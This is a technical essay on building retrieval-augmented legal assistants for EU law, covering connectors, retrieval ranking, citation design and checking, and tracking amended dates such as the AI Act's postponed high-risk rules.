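Developers increasingly connect language models to outside data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use databases and other tools. A good legal connector would let a model look up provisions as needed, so the developer would not have to copy the whole collection first.

The EU's interfaces include Cellar and a EUR-Lex webservice for registered users. As of early December 2026, EUR-Lex does not appear to offer an official MCP connector, but independent developers have built several. cyanheads' *eur-lex-mcp-server* accepts a CELEX number, an ELI or an Official Journal reference and returns the matching work in Cellar. Glama's *eurlex-mcp-server* has 11 tools, including one that finds which acts cite, amend or repeal each other.

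Systems built on the official interfaces still need maintenance. In October 2026 EUR-Lex changed the subject terms it uses for judgments. As EUR-Lex warned users, webservice searches that use the old general terms now leave out case law. A system that hasn't been updated could stop finding judgments like *AF* even though its searches for legislation still work.

France has a heavily used programming interface to its national law. DILA, the government's legal publisher, counted 340 million requests to its programming interfaces in 2025, compared with 198 million visits to its legal website, Légifrance. A French law firm has built an MCP connector, *OpenLegi*, on the Légifrance interface. Since spring 2025, Germany has been publicly testing a new portal that will cover only federal law. It is due to replace three separate sites for legislation, judgments and administrative rules, and to include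 an open programming interface, according to *Open Data in der Justiz* (2026), a paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom.

In the first phase of a joint project, which ended in April 2026, the UK's Government Digital Service and The National Archives examined whether official legislation and case law were ready for AI. They tried MCP at a hackathon with 40 lawyers, policymakers, data scientists and engineers. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reports early evidence that MCP made AI output significantly better, but gives no figures. They decided not to start by building their own chatbot, since large AI companies were already working on the same problem with far more money. They concluded that government could contribute more by developing ways to check whether AI answers are trustworthy.

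## Retrieving the provision that answers the question

A system can use official identifiers to fetch and cite Article 8(2) of the patients' rights directive, but retrieval must first find that this is the relevant provision from the question. If retrieval fails, the language model must answer from its training or from other passages it receives.

### From text to a ranked list

A retrieval system can split its documents into chunks every few hundred characters or along divisions in the text, such as articles. It then compares the vector of each chunk, also called its embedding, with the vector of the question, usually by cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, this is

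cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q*₁*p*₁ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (√(*q*₁² + … + *q*ₙ²) · √(*p*₁² + … + *p*ₙ²)).

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The simplest vectors count words. Suppose the woman who needs a hip replacement asks, "Will my home country reimburse me?" Count only three expressions: "reimburse" in any form, "home country", and "Member State of affiliation", which is the Directive's term for the home country. Her question gives the vector (1, 1, 0). Article 7(1) of the Directive uses "reimbursed" once and the official term twice, which gives (1, 0, 2). The similarity is

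(1·1 + 1·0 + 0·2) / (√2 · √5) ≈ 0.32.

In AskEP's post on healthcare abroad, the European Parliament (2025) describes "the right to be reimbursed by your home country". That phrase has the same vector as the question, so the similarity between them is 1, and the post scores well above the provision it paraphrases.

Embedding models narrow the gap by learning, from large amounts of text, which expressions have similar meanings. Further training on legal text can help. In *LEMUR*, Baba Ahmadi, Strich and colleagues (2026) trained three models on EU environmental legislation, which made them better at finding the right act, especially in Latvian and Maltese. But the test queries were the acts' own opening lines, which are much closer to legal language than a citizen's question is, and the models only had to find an act, not a provision within it.

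Many systems add a keyword search, usually BM25, which favours chunks that contain the question's words and gives rare words more weight. BM25 is good at finding exact terms such as "S2" or "883/2004". *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) merges the two ranked lists by giving each chunk 1/(60 + its rank) from each list and adding the results. A chunk ranked fifth on both lists scores higher (about 0.031) than one ranked first on one list and fiftieth on the other (about 0.025).

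Some systems, including GOV.UK's chatbot, then re-rank the best candidates, typically with a slower model that processes the question together with each candidate. This model may detect that a passage concerns emergencies and not planned surgery, but it can't recover a provision that the first search missed.

### Why the right provision is hard to find

Different acts often contain similar rules. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions for good patient information provision on cross-border healthcare* (2019) notes that both the social security regulations and the Directive cover the cost of treatment abroad, but on different terms. A search for "cost of treatment abroad" will therefore find close matches in both. The same can happen within one act, as with Articles 19 and 20 of Regulation 883/2004.

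Legislators also put definitions and exceptions in separate articles. Article 7(8) of the Directive restricts prior authorisation to the cases in Article 8, without mentioning hospital stays. Article 8(2) mentions overnight stays but relies on Article 3 for the meaning of "healthcare". A system that retrieves only one of these provisions will miss part of the rule.

Jalocha and Michelsen (2026), in *CRAwLeR*, tested searches for provisions that can be understood only by following a cross-reference. One example is a rule that reimburses the police for costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". A system needs the content of paragraph 4(1) to match this rule to a question about an officer who fails to complete training through their own fault. They wrote such questions from Danish and Polish law and removed those that an ordinary search could answer. The best method placed the right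 chunk in the top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones.

These questions are hard by design, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on everyday searches. Some are also flawed. In a manual check, about 80% of a sample worked as intended. Still, even when the right chunk reached the top ten, the passage it referred to often ranked higher.

In one method, from the AI company Anthropic, a language model reads the whole document and writes a short explanation of each chunk, which the system adds to the chunk before embedding it. Late chunking instead embeds the whole document first and divides it afterwards, so that each chunk's vector reflects the surrounding text. An Austrian regulator added cross-references by hand.

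The third difficulty is that people don't ask questions in statutory language. Article 8(2) refers to care that involves "overnight hospital accommodation" and doesn't mention hips or surgery. The woman's question lacks legal terms and involves several provisions. According to *LegalMALR* (2026), a paper on searching Chinese statutes, either trait makes a question hard for both keyword search and embeddings.

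A language model can rewrite the question before the search. Zubaer and colleagues turned each of their exam cases into three to five legal concepts or questions, which tripled the share of relevant provisions among the first 50 results. But this rewriting requires some legal knowledge. In the healthcare example, the model would have to add "prior authorisation", which the woman never mentioned.

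### Passages from the wrong document

In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) used their metric, document-level retrieval mismatch, to measure the share of retrieved chunks that come from a document other than the one containing the answer. If eight of ten chunks come from other documents, the mismatch is 80%.

The tests covered English privacy policies, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and other contracts. For the non-disclosure agreements, a standard system had a mismatch above 95% in a pool of 362 documents. These agreements are nearly identical apart from details such as names and dates, so a question about one resembles almost all of them.

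Their remedy is to add a summary of the document to every chunk:

1. A language model writes a summary of each document, about 150 characters long.
2. A program cuts the document into chunks of up to 500 characters.
3. It puts the summary in front of every chunk.
4. It embeds the chunks with their summaries.

One test question was whether the recipient under a company's non-disclosure agreement could independently develop similar information. The standard system returned the heading of another company's agreement. It found the right clause when it used summaries that named the companies.

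Summaries roughly halved the share of retrieved chunks that came from the wrong document. In the chosen configuration, that share was still about 19%, and the search found 42% of the relevant text. Both figures are averages over searches that returned between 1 and 64 chunks.

Reuter and colleagues also worked with two legal experts on a prompt for more detailed summaries, which covered the parties, exclusions and duration, among other things. These summaries did no better overall. In the example above, the search found the right agreement but returned its introduction, which did not help answer the question. A dense summary may outweigh the chunk's own content.

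Adding keyword search barely helped either. When it counted for three quarters of the score, mismatch fell by about one percentage point, but the share of relevant text found dropped to 37%. A weight of one quarter raised that share slightly, to 42.5%, but brought in more irrelevant text.

The tests included no legislation, and the example question named the company whose agreement it concerned, whereas a citizen usually doesn't know which act applies. A summary could help a search distinguish the patients' rights directive from a regulation on medical devices, but it would help less in choosing between the directive and Regulation 883/2004, since both concern treatment abroad. Legislation has official titles, which can provide some of the information a summary would. Zubaer and colleagues included the law's name and the provision's number in the text they indexed.

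### Splitting along articles

Splitting a legal text by article keeps the words in Article 8(2) that limit authorisation together with the overnight stays they apply to, whereas splitting it into fixed lengths could separate them. *Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of splitting 480 Chinese legal documents, using 2,475 questions. A language model drafted most of the questions from the documents, and annotators with a background in law selected the questions and marked the passages that answer them.

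The table shows the share of questions for which the search found the right passage when the index contained paragraph-like chunks, whole articles, or both.

| Language model | Paragraph-like chunks | Articles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.0% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-max | 78.0% | 82.1% | 85.2% |

Articles did better than paragraph-like chunks in every row, and the combination did best. The size of the gains is less certain. The search runs before the language model writes an answer, yet the results differ between models, and Li and colleagues do not explain why. In another of their tables, the paragraph results of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 are swapped. They also did not test true fixed-length splitting, which ignores meaning and might do worse than their paragraph-like chunks.

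Even when articles are kept whole, retrieval can fail on indirect questions. When asked about buying a drone, the system retrieved passages about purchases but missed the rule requiring owners to register. Answering the hip replacement question requires a similar inference, linking the operation to a night in hospital and the overnight stay to authorisation.

Long articles are also hard to index. Article 7 of the Directive has 11 paragraphs, which cover subjects including the right to reimbursement, the cap and the limits on authorisation, and a single vector for the whole article would blend them. Ford, Rane and Leavy (2026), in *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, kept articles whole up to 2,000 characters and split longer ones. When someone asked their system what Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation says, it retrieved only sentence fragments, probably because the article exceeds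 that limit. For EU acts, a better unit may be the numbered paragraph, with the article's number and heading attached. The tags in the official XML make it possible to split the text this way.

### Chat-EUR-Lex

*Improving the accessibility of EU laws* (Cherubini, Romano and colleagues, 2024) describes Chat-EUR-Lex, a project that applied this kind of retrieval to EU legislation. An Italian public research institute ran the project with the company Aptus.AI.

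They collected 19,062 acts in English and 18,164 in Italian, all in force and from 2014 to 2023. They used the latest consolidated version of amended acts, and left out corrigenda and any document that EUR-Lex did not provide in XML or HTML. Splitting the acts produced about 371,000 chunks, roughly ten per act.

The system has the usual RAG design. A crawler downloads the acts in advance, and GPT-4 writes each answer from the retrieved chunks, the question and the earlier conversation. The user sees the answer and the passages it is based on.

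The project also ran a survey, which 297 people completed. Of the Italian respondents, 48% said they mainly used Google to find legal documents, compared with 37% who mainly used EUR-Lex's own search.

The preliminary results were encouraging but included no figures. When the retrieved passages fitted the question, GPT-4's answers were concise and accurate, and the system matched human experts on simple questions. It did worse on short or vague questions and on those needing several documents. Cherubini and colleagues also saw the large number of chunks as a challenge for retrieval. They considered narrowing the search with metadata and using an embedding model built for legal text.

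Her question would be hard for this system. It is short, and a full answer draws on a regulation, a directive and national law. The collection may not contain the EU acts, and better ranking cannot retrieve an act that is missing. If the years the collection covers refer to when acts were adopted, it excludes both Regulation 883/2004 and the 2011 Directive.

### When explanations and laws share an index

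Chat-EUR-Lex indexed only legal acts, so blog posts could not displace them, as they can in an index that contains both. AskEP's post and the European Commission's overview page both use the term "home country", as a citizen would, but the Directive does not. If a system passes on only five chunks, explanatory texts could take all five places.

Ford and colleagues encountered this problem in a collection of 242 documents on AI regulation, from the EU's AI Act to national strategies and reports. Semantic search often ranked secondary sources above primary legislation, although the paper does not report how frequently. Zubaer and colleagues provide indirect evidence from German law. Legal concepts of the kind a case raises appeared in 38.5% of court decisions but only 0.39% of statute passages. These are lawyers' terms, not everyday ones, but the figures show that statutes rarely name the concepts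 people use to discuss them.

To correct the ranking, Ford and colleagues multiply each chunk's score by a factor that depends on its legal status. In their system a lower score means a closer match. Enacted legislation gets a factor of 0.6 and proposed legislation 0.8, while other documents keep their original score. A document that the user mentions by name gets a further factor of 0.7.

Suppose AskEP's post scores 0.50 and Article 8(2) scores 0.70. The factor reduces the article's score to 0.42, which puts it first. If the article had started at 0.90, it would end at 0.54 and still rank below the post. The factor also applies equally to all enacted provisions, so it cannot help a system choose Article 20 of the Regulation over Article 19.

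For questions about a specific article in a known document, the system skips the similarity search and looks up the article directly. This is reliable but only helps people who already know what to cite. The system also falls back on EU-level texts when it finds no document from an EU country. This rule is riskier for healthcare, because a patient cannot learn from those texts whether her country requires authorisation.

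Ford and colleagues tested the whole system on 50 questions. On average, the retrieved passages supported 87% of the claims in an answer. They did not test the system without the factors, so the results do not show how much the weighting helped.

Other systems use authority differently. *Legal-R1* (2026) gives each court decision a single score that combines its relevance with the court's authority. *LawCompass* (2026) sorts sources by authority after retrieval and instructs the language model to cite the highest-ranking ones first. This sorting works only if the search has already found the provision. Chouhan and Gertz don't describe any weighting by authority for LexGuide.

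A high legal rank does not make a provision useful, either. Article 56 TFEU ranks above the Directive but does not mention overnight hospital care. A system could instead filter out law that was not in force on the relevant date, search primary and explanatory sources separately, and reserve places for each in the results.

### From the explanation to the provision

Explanatory texts could also help a system find the law. Zubaer and colleagues tested this with headnotes, short summaries of court decisions that mostly come from a legal publisher. Each headnote lists the provisions that matter to the decision. The system searches the headnotes, which use the vocabulary of legal discussion, then looks up the listed provisions and gives them to the language model.

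The test used 81 exam cases in German public law. The model solutions cite 52 provisions on average, and the table shows how many of these each method found. Even a perfect search that returned ten passages would find about 19% of them.

| Method | Passages | Cited provisions found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword and embedding search | 10 | 3.5% |
| The same search with re-ranking | 10 | 5.3% |
| Provisions named by a language model, then search | 10 | 9.6% |
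| Keyword and embedding search | 50 | 8.5% |
| Provisions named by a language model, then search | 50 | 16.5% |
| The same, plus provisions listed with headnotes | 50 | 23.9% |

Following the headnotes to the provisions raised the share from 16.5% to 23.9%. Giving the model the text of the headnotes instead did not significantly improve its essays.

Better retrieval improved essay scores only modestly overall. No search method raised any model's score by more than 4.1 points out of 100. Supplying nearly all the cited provisions directly raised scores by about 2 to 6 points. Language models graded the essays, with no human marks to check them against, but the result suggests that applying the law is a separate difficulty from finding it. An exam essay differs from a citizen's question, where a single provision may settle the matter and the person needs to be able to cite that provision.

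AskEP's posts link to web pages instead of listing provisions as headnotes do, so a system would need an extra step to use them. It could find the post on healthcare abroad, follow a link to the Directive, and then search only within that act. This would remove most competing passages, and the search could also find Article 8(2), which the post omits. The method would fail if the link was broken or led only to a press release, and the system would still need a separate search for national law.

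A system could also follow citations in the text of an answer. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) describes a program that did this for 67,868 provisions cited in legal answers. The program worked out which law, version and provision each citation referred to, then checked whether the answer used the provision's words. Only 19,219 citations named the law, but the program could identify it from the context for 92% of the rest. It found 51,694 of the provisions and confirmed 19,012 by their wording, or 28% of all those cited.

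An unconfirmed link may still be correct, because an answer can paraphrase a provision accurately. AskEP's posts paraphrase the law in plain language, so they would probably do badly on such a test.

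## Attaching citations to the answer

Suppose the search retrieves Article 8(2) of the patients' rights directive and passes it to the language model. The woman who needs a hip replacement must still be able to see which sentence of the answer rests on it. A system can make that link before the model writes the answer, while it writes or afterwards.

| Strategy | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
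| Cite while writing | The question and numbered passages | Sentences with markers such as [3] |
| Quote first | The question and the passages | Exact quotations, then sentences written from them |
| Search afterwards | A finished answer | The same answer, sometimes edited, with a passage attached to each sentence |

### Citing while writing

The program numbers the passages and prompts the model to end each sentence with the number of the passage that supports it. This takes a single call to the model, but the model generates the number like any other word, so nothing guarantees that it is correct.

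A document's position can affect whether a model cites it more than its content does. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) gave models five documents for each biomedical question, and 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two. The models also tended to omit citations when the question called for a yes or no, as "Will my insurance pay?" does.

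A model may also write a sentence from its training and then cite a passage that looks similar. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tests this on Command R+, a model trained for RAG, by inserting statements from the model's answers into unrelated documents. The model cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful in this sense on questions based on Wikipedia. Training that rewarded models for correct answers did not lower the rate.

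A citation added this way can still be valid if Article 8(2) supports the sentence. But it wrongly implies that the model drew the sentence from that provision. The model may be recalling an older wording of the rule, and a link to the current text would hide that.

### Quoting first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order:

1. The model copies out the parts of the sources that bear on the question. A program looks for each quotation in the sources and discards any it cannot find.
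2. The model groups the quotations, one group for each sentence of the answer.
3. It writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group, which then serves as the citation.

They compared this with bracketed numbers, using Google's Gemini for both. In one variant, the model did steps 2 and 3 together. An automatic classifier judged whether the cited text supported each sentence. Length is in tokens (words or pieces of words).

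| Task and method | Sentences supported | Cited text per sentence | Sentences with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, bracketed numbers | 49.8% | 2,153 tokens | 26.9% |
| Questions, quote first | 78.7% | 65 tokens | 0% |
| Questions, quote first, steps 2 and 3 together | 89.3% | 48 tokens | 0% |
| Summaries, bracketed numbers | 88.7% | 844 tokens | 3.4% |
| Summaries, quote first | 79.5% | 93 tokens | 0% |
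| Summaries, quote first, steps 2 and 3 together | 72.8% | 75 tokens | 1.5% |

Quoting first gave better support for answers to questions but worse support for summaries. In both tasks it left the reader far less text to check, and it cut fact-checking effort by more than half. *LAQuer* (2025) notes that it also makes the model generate more text.

The weak point is the model's selection of passages. If it selects Article 7(1) but omits Article 8(2), every sentence that follows can have a proper source while the answer misleads the woman about authorisation. Short quotations can also leave out the lines above them, so a legal question-answering system could show the whole provision and highlight the quoted words.

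Models also copy inexactly. Yeginbergen and colleagues tried two remedies on small models. The first restricts the model while it quotes, so that each word must continue a real passage. The second lets the model write freely, then replaces a near-quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document if the two share enough words (a score of at least 0.7 out of 1). This replacement raised one model's score for citing the right passage from 13 to 62 out of 100 on general-knowledge questions, but lowered another's from 29 to 21 on biomedical questions.

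Such a repair needs a stricter threshold for legislation, because two versions of a paragraph that differ only in "may" and "shall" share nearly all their words. The repair would restore the official wording in the quotation, but the sentence beside it could still be based on the model's misquotation.

### Searching for sources afterwards

In the third strategy, a program takes each sentence of a finished answer, searches the collection for the closest matching passage and attaches it as a citation. This works on any text, including text that a person wrote. But the search returns a passage even when the sentence is wrong and nothing in the collection supports it.

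*AQuAECHR* (Weidinger, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared this strategy with citing while writing, on questions about the European Court of Human Rights. This non-EU court hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its registry publishes guides to its case law that cite judgments by paragraph. AskEP's posts lack such references. GPT-3.5 wrote questions from the guides and picked out the sentences that answer them. After filtering, the dataset had 1,116 questions, with an average of 7.8 cited paragraphs per answer. A legal expert helped write the prompts and rated 300 sample pairs.

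They tested four open models: Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, and SaulLM-7B, a version of Mistral with further training on legal text. Each model used four methods:

- **Retrieve, then write.** The model receives passages and cites them as it writes.
- **Retrieve repeatedly, then write (LLatrieval).** The model first judges whether the passages are sufficient, and searches again for what is missing.
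- **Write, then search.** The model answers from memory, and a program attaches a passage to each sentence.
- **Write, search and edit (RARR).** The model also revises sentences that disagree with the passages found.

The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3 70B. "Supported" is the share of sentences with citations that are entailed by the paragraphs they cite, according to another language model. The next two columns compare the citations with those in the guides, first by exact paragraph and then more loosely by meaning. All three scores are out of 100.

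| Method | Supported | Same paragraphs | Similar content | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, then write | 68.5 | 7.3 | 45.7 | 5.7 |
| Retrieve repeatedly, then write | 70.3 | 7.8 | 46.7 | 4.7 |
| Write, then search | 4.1 | 0.2 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Write, search and edit | 25.6 | 3.1 | 66.6 | 15.5 |

Searching for sources after writing the answer left only about 4% of cited sentences supported, whichever model wrote them. Retrieving sources before writing raised this to 54% to 72% for the three general models, but only to 15% to 17% for SaulLM, apparently because its legal training had weakened its ability to follow instructions.

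Weidinger and colleagues conclude that searching after answering did not improve citation quality and that editing did not solve the problem. The editing method scores highest on similar content, but it attaches about three times as many citations as the retrieve-first methods, so it has more chances of a match. The expert, who ranked Mistral's answers to 20 questions, placed the editing method's citations slightly below those of both retrieve-first methods.

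The models also edited very little, because they rarely found any disagreement between a sentence and a passage. Llama 3 8B changed the most sentences, 727 of 22,447. One of its edits reversed a correct statement. The original described certain restrictions as arbitrary, in line with the Court's ruling, but the edited version called them lawful and proportionate, which contradicted both the Court and the retrieved passage.

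Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, viewed citing afterwards more favourably. On one set of general questions, citing afterwards found 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for citing while writing. On a fact-checking set, citing while writing was more accurate (94 out of 100, against 75) but found 27% of the expected sources, compared with 74% for citing afterwards. Retrieval brought the largest gains under both approaches.

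The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In AQuAECHR, the models that searched for sources after answering had also written their answers from memory, so the comparison doesn't separate the timing of the citation from whether the model had the law in its prompt. Having the law in the prompt probably explains most of the gap. A system can have both advantages if it writes from retrieved provisions and then attaches or corrects citations to them in a second pass.

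### Passage numbers instead of addresses

Models that write out web addresses sometimes invent them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten commercial systems in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Between 3% and 13% of the cited addresses had probably never existed, and 5% to 18% did not open. When they gave three models a link checker, the share of dead links fell below 1%.

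A legal system can prevent the problem, because it already knows where its passages came from:

1. Code numbers each retrieved provision and stores its CELEX number, ELI, version date and text under that number.
2. The model receives the numbers and the text, and outputs only a marker such as [3].
3. Code looks up the marker, rejects it if it is not on the list, and inserts the link and the stored wording.

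*LawCompass* uses such a list. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a Claude feature, describes a similar mechanism. A developer can supply each provision as a separate block, and the model points to the blocks it cites. Code then copies out their text, so the model never retypes it. The software developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with naming this kind of copying "deterministic quoting".

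This design prevents invented addresses, altered quotations and citations to documents the system never retrieved, but it still allows misgrounded citations. For example, the model can write [3], for Article 19 of Regulation 883/2004, when the correct marker is [4], for Article 20. The link will open a genuine official text, which may make the error more convincing. The model can also type "Article 8(9)" in the sentence itself, unless a program checks the prose as well as the markers.

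Some sentences may also have no citation. Anthropic advises developers to check for missing citations and warns that a prompt that asks only for structured data may produce few or none. A list of sources at the end is weaker still. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), the GOV.UK chatbot's model returns an answer and a list of the pages it is based on. Readers can open the pages but have to work out which one supports which sentence.

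### Checking the finished answer

The easiest check is whether the cited provision exists. *Bundesrecht* (2026) presents a tool that checks this for German statutes. It splits a citation into its parts, expands abbreviations into a standard form and looks up the text.

The reliability of a lookup depends on how complete the collection is. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI checkers on American legal briefs. For 132 of the correct citations, a free case-law database returned no result. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. EU acts are easier to look up, but EUR-Lex does not hold the text of every national measure. If a lookup there fails, the system should report that it could not confirm the citation, not that the law doesn't exist.

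The next check compares quotations with the source. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) counts a statute citation as authentic only if the quoted words appear in the official text and the name and number match. Ordinary code does this matching better than a language model. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) examined cases in which GPT-5 had wrongly accepted a citation with a quotation, and in 92% of them the quotation was not on the cited page. However, matching does not detect omissions, so a quotation from Article 7(8) that stops just before the exception still passes.

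The hardest part is deciding whether the passage supports the statement. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and briefs and changed either the case or only the page. Models caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In about two thirds of the missed errors that Verma analysed, GPT-5 attributed to the page an express statement it did not contain. Verma left out statutes, but confusing Article 19 with Article 20 is much like citing the wrong page.

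False alarms limit what such a checker can do. Suppose that 10 of 100 citations point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning on court opinions, the checker would catch 6 of them and wrongly flag about 12 of the 90 correct ones. A stricter prompt caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Newer models may do better, and EU provisions are shorter and easier to look up than pages of American judgments. The best checker Liu and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, found 63% of the planted errors, and 76% of its flags were correct.

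### When to answer in part or not at all

At a false-alarm rate of 13%, an answer with five correct citations would be flagged about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50, if the errors are independent). A system that withheld every flagged answer would therefore refuse far too often. Better responses to a flag are to search again, rewrite the sentence or mark the citation as unconfirmed.

Deleting a flagged sentence can make an answer worse. Suppose the draft says that the woman can pay first and claim the money back, and then that her country may require authorisation. If the checker wrongly rejects the second sentence and the system deletes it, the remaining answer is well sourced but no longer tells her that she may need authorisation. The system should therefore keep or remove a rule and its exception together.

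The system should give a partial answer when it can support some of what the person needs and can name what is missing. For the hip replacement, it could cite Article 8(2), explain that it has not found her country's rules on authorisation, and refer her to the national contact point. If it doesn't know which country insures her, it should ask. It should decline to answer when it finds no relevant provision, or when the missing part could reverse the answer and it cannot flag the gap clearly.

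*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes a similar approach for the UK government's chatbot, which gives a partial answer when GOV.UK does not cover the whole question. The team would rather the chatbot admit a limitation or give no answer than mislead someone.

### Maat: turning to the web when the database falls short

A system can also look elsewhere. *Maat* (2026) describes a research assistant for competition law with a database of 1,609 cases from the European Commission and Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. If someone asks about a case that is not in the database, perhaps because it is too recent, Maat searches the web:

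1. Perplexity Sonar, a language model with web search, suggests up to five cases.
2. A Google search looks for a page about each case on the relevant authority's website.
3. Maat drops any case without such a page, on the assumption that Perplexity invented it.
4. It compares the official descriptions of the remaining cases with the question, and drops those that do not fit.

This is a sensible way to check that a case exists, but it will also discard a real case if the search misses its official page. For questions about a specific case, Maat retrieves eight passages from the decision and cites them by page. For general questions, such as what counts as abuse of a dominant position, it uses Perplexity to answer from the web, using only sources that competition experts have approved. When a question is ambiguous, Maat asks the user to clarify.

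Nine experts contributed to a blind evaluation of Maat and four other assistants on 15 questions, with answers scored out of five. On the eight questions about cases, Maat averaged 4.6, and the best of the other assistants, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 2.4. On the seven general questions, Claude averaged 3.5 and Maat 2.9. Two of the five points were for the quality of references and the use of citations in the text, which Maat was built to provide. With so few questions, the size of either gap is uncertain.

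The two routes draw their answers from different sources. An answer from the database rests on a decision that the developers collected and indexed in advance, with a known page and link. Some of the labels come from a language model, though, which extracted 85% of the titles correctly in a sample of 34 German cases. A general answer rests on whatever the approved websites contained at that moment, as selected and summarised by an outside company's model, so the system should save a dated copy of those pages.

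Maat's interface shows which tools are running while the user waits, but a reader who later checks a citation needs that information beside the citation. The typed tags in LawCompass, such as [statute 1] and [web 1], come closer, but they mix what kind of text the source is with how the system obtained it. A web search can find a primary source, such as a regulation on EUR-Lex, and a carefully maintained database can contain an explanatory one, such as an AskEP post. An interface could label both the kind of text and how it was obtained, for example "EU directive, stored copy" or "Blog post, no legal force, found on the web on 5 December 2026".

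## Keeping answers in step with amended law

A system can find the right provision, quote it exactly and link to the official text, and still give an answer that an amendment has made wrong. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems by a year or more. As of early December 2026, an assistant that missed this change would tell some companies they are breaking rules that do not apply yet.

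### From publication to repeal

An act is published when it appears in the Official Journal. It becomes part of the law when it enters into force, and its rules start to affect the people they concern on its date of application. An amendment changes the act's wording, and a repeal ends the act.

The dates on which a law is published, enters into force and begins to apply can be years apart. The EU published the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, and its general date of application was 2 August 2026.

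Official pages sometimes confuse entry into force with application. In an FAQ on the AI Act, the European Commission writes that the duties for one group of high-risk systems "will enter into force on 2 December 2027". The duties have been in force since 2024 and start to apply on that date. Most readers would not mind the error, but a program that extracts dates from the page would store this one as the date of entry into force.

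Repealed law still matters for past events. An importer in a dispute about goods that arrived in January 2011 needs the customs rules in force that month. The UK government's legislation website can show *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 2454/93* (2011) as it stood on 1 January 2011. It marks the act as repealed and the displayed version as superseded on 5 December 2014. A system that deleted repealed acts from its collection could not answer the importer's question.

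### How the high-risk dates moved

The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment. Article 6(1) covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The original wording of Article 113, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set a general date of 2 August 2026 with a few exceptions. Point (c) postponed Article 6(1) to 2 August 2027. Annex III systems had no exception, so the general date applied to them.

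The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced point (c) and added new prohibitions.

| Rules | Original date | Date since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General date of application | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
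| Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Recital 40 of the signed *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

The change took eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026, and member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May, as the Council of the EU told Parliament in a letter. Parliament voted on the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The text was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old date.

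The old dates were the law until 27 July, but the European Parliament's March press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, already had "delayed application" in its headline. A system that treated the press release as law would have made the opposite error, giving companies later dates that were not yet law.

### Four places where an old date survives

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants asks on 5 December 2026 whether the high-risk rules apply to it. They do not apply until 2 December 2027, under Article 113, third paragraph, point (c)(i). If the software is already on the market by then, Article 111(2) normally makes the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

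An assistant that relied on material from 2024 or 2025 would probably give the old date, 2 August 2026, as the day the rules began to apply. That date can enter its answer at four points.

The first is the model's training data. A language model whose training ended before July 2026 can only have learned the old dates as law. Later models may have seen both the old and new dates, but the old ones had been on the web for two years by then.

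Explanatory sources can also lead an assistant to wrong answers, and two pages from the European Parliament could lead it to two different ones. In a briefing on the Act's timeline, EPRS (2025), the Parliament's research service, gave 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and expected the Act to be fully effective by 2027. As of April 2026, the Parliament's public explainer, *EU AI Act*, stated that the duties for high-risk systems would apply 36 months after entry into force, in August 2027. That was too simple even under the original text, which set a period of only 24 months for Annex III systems.

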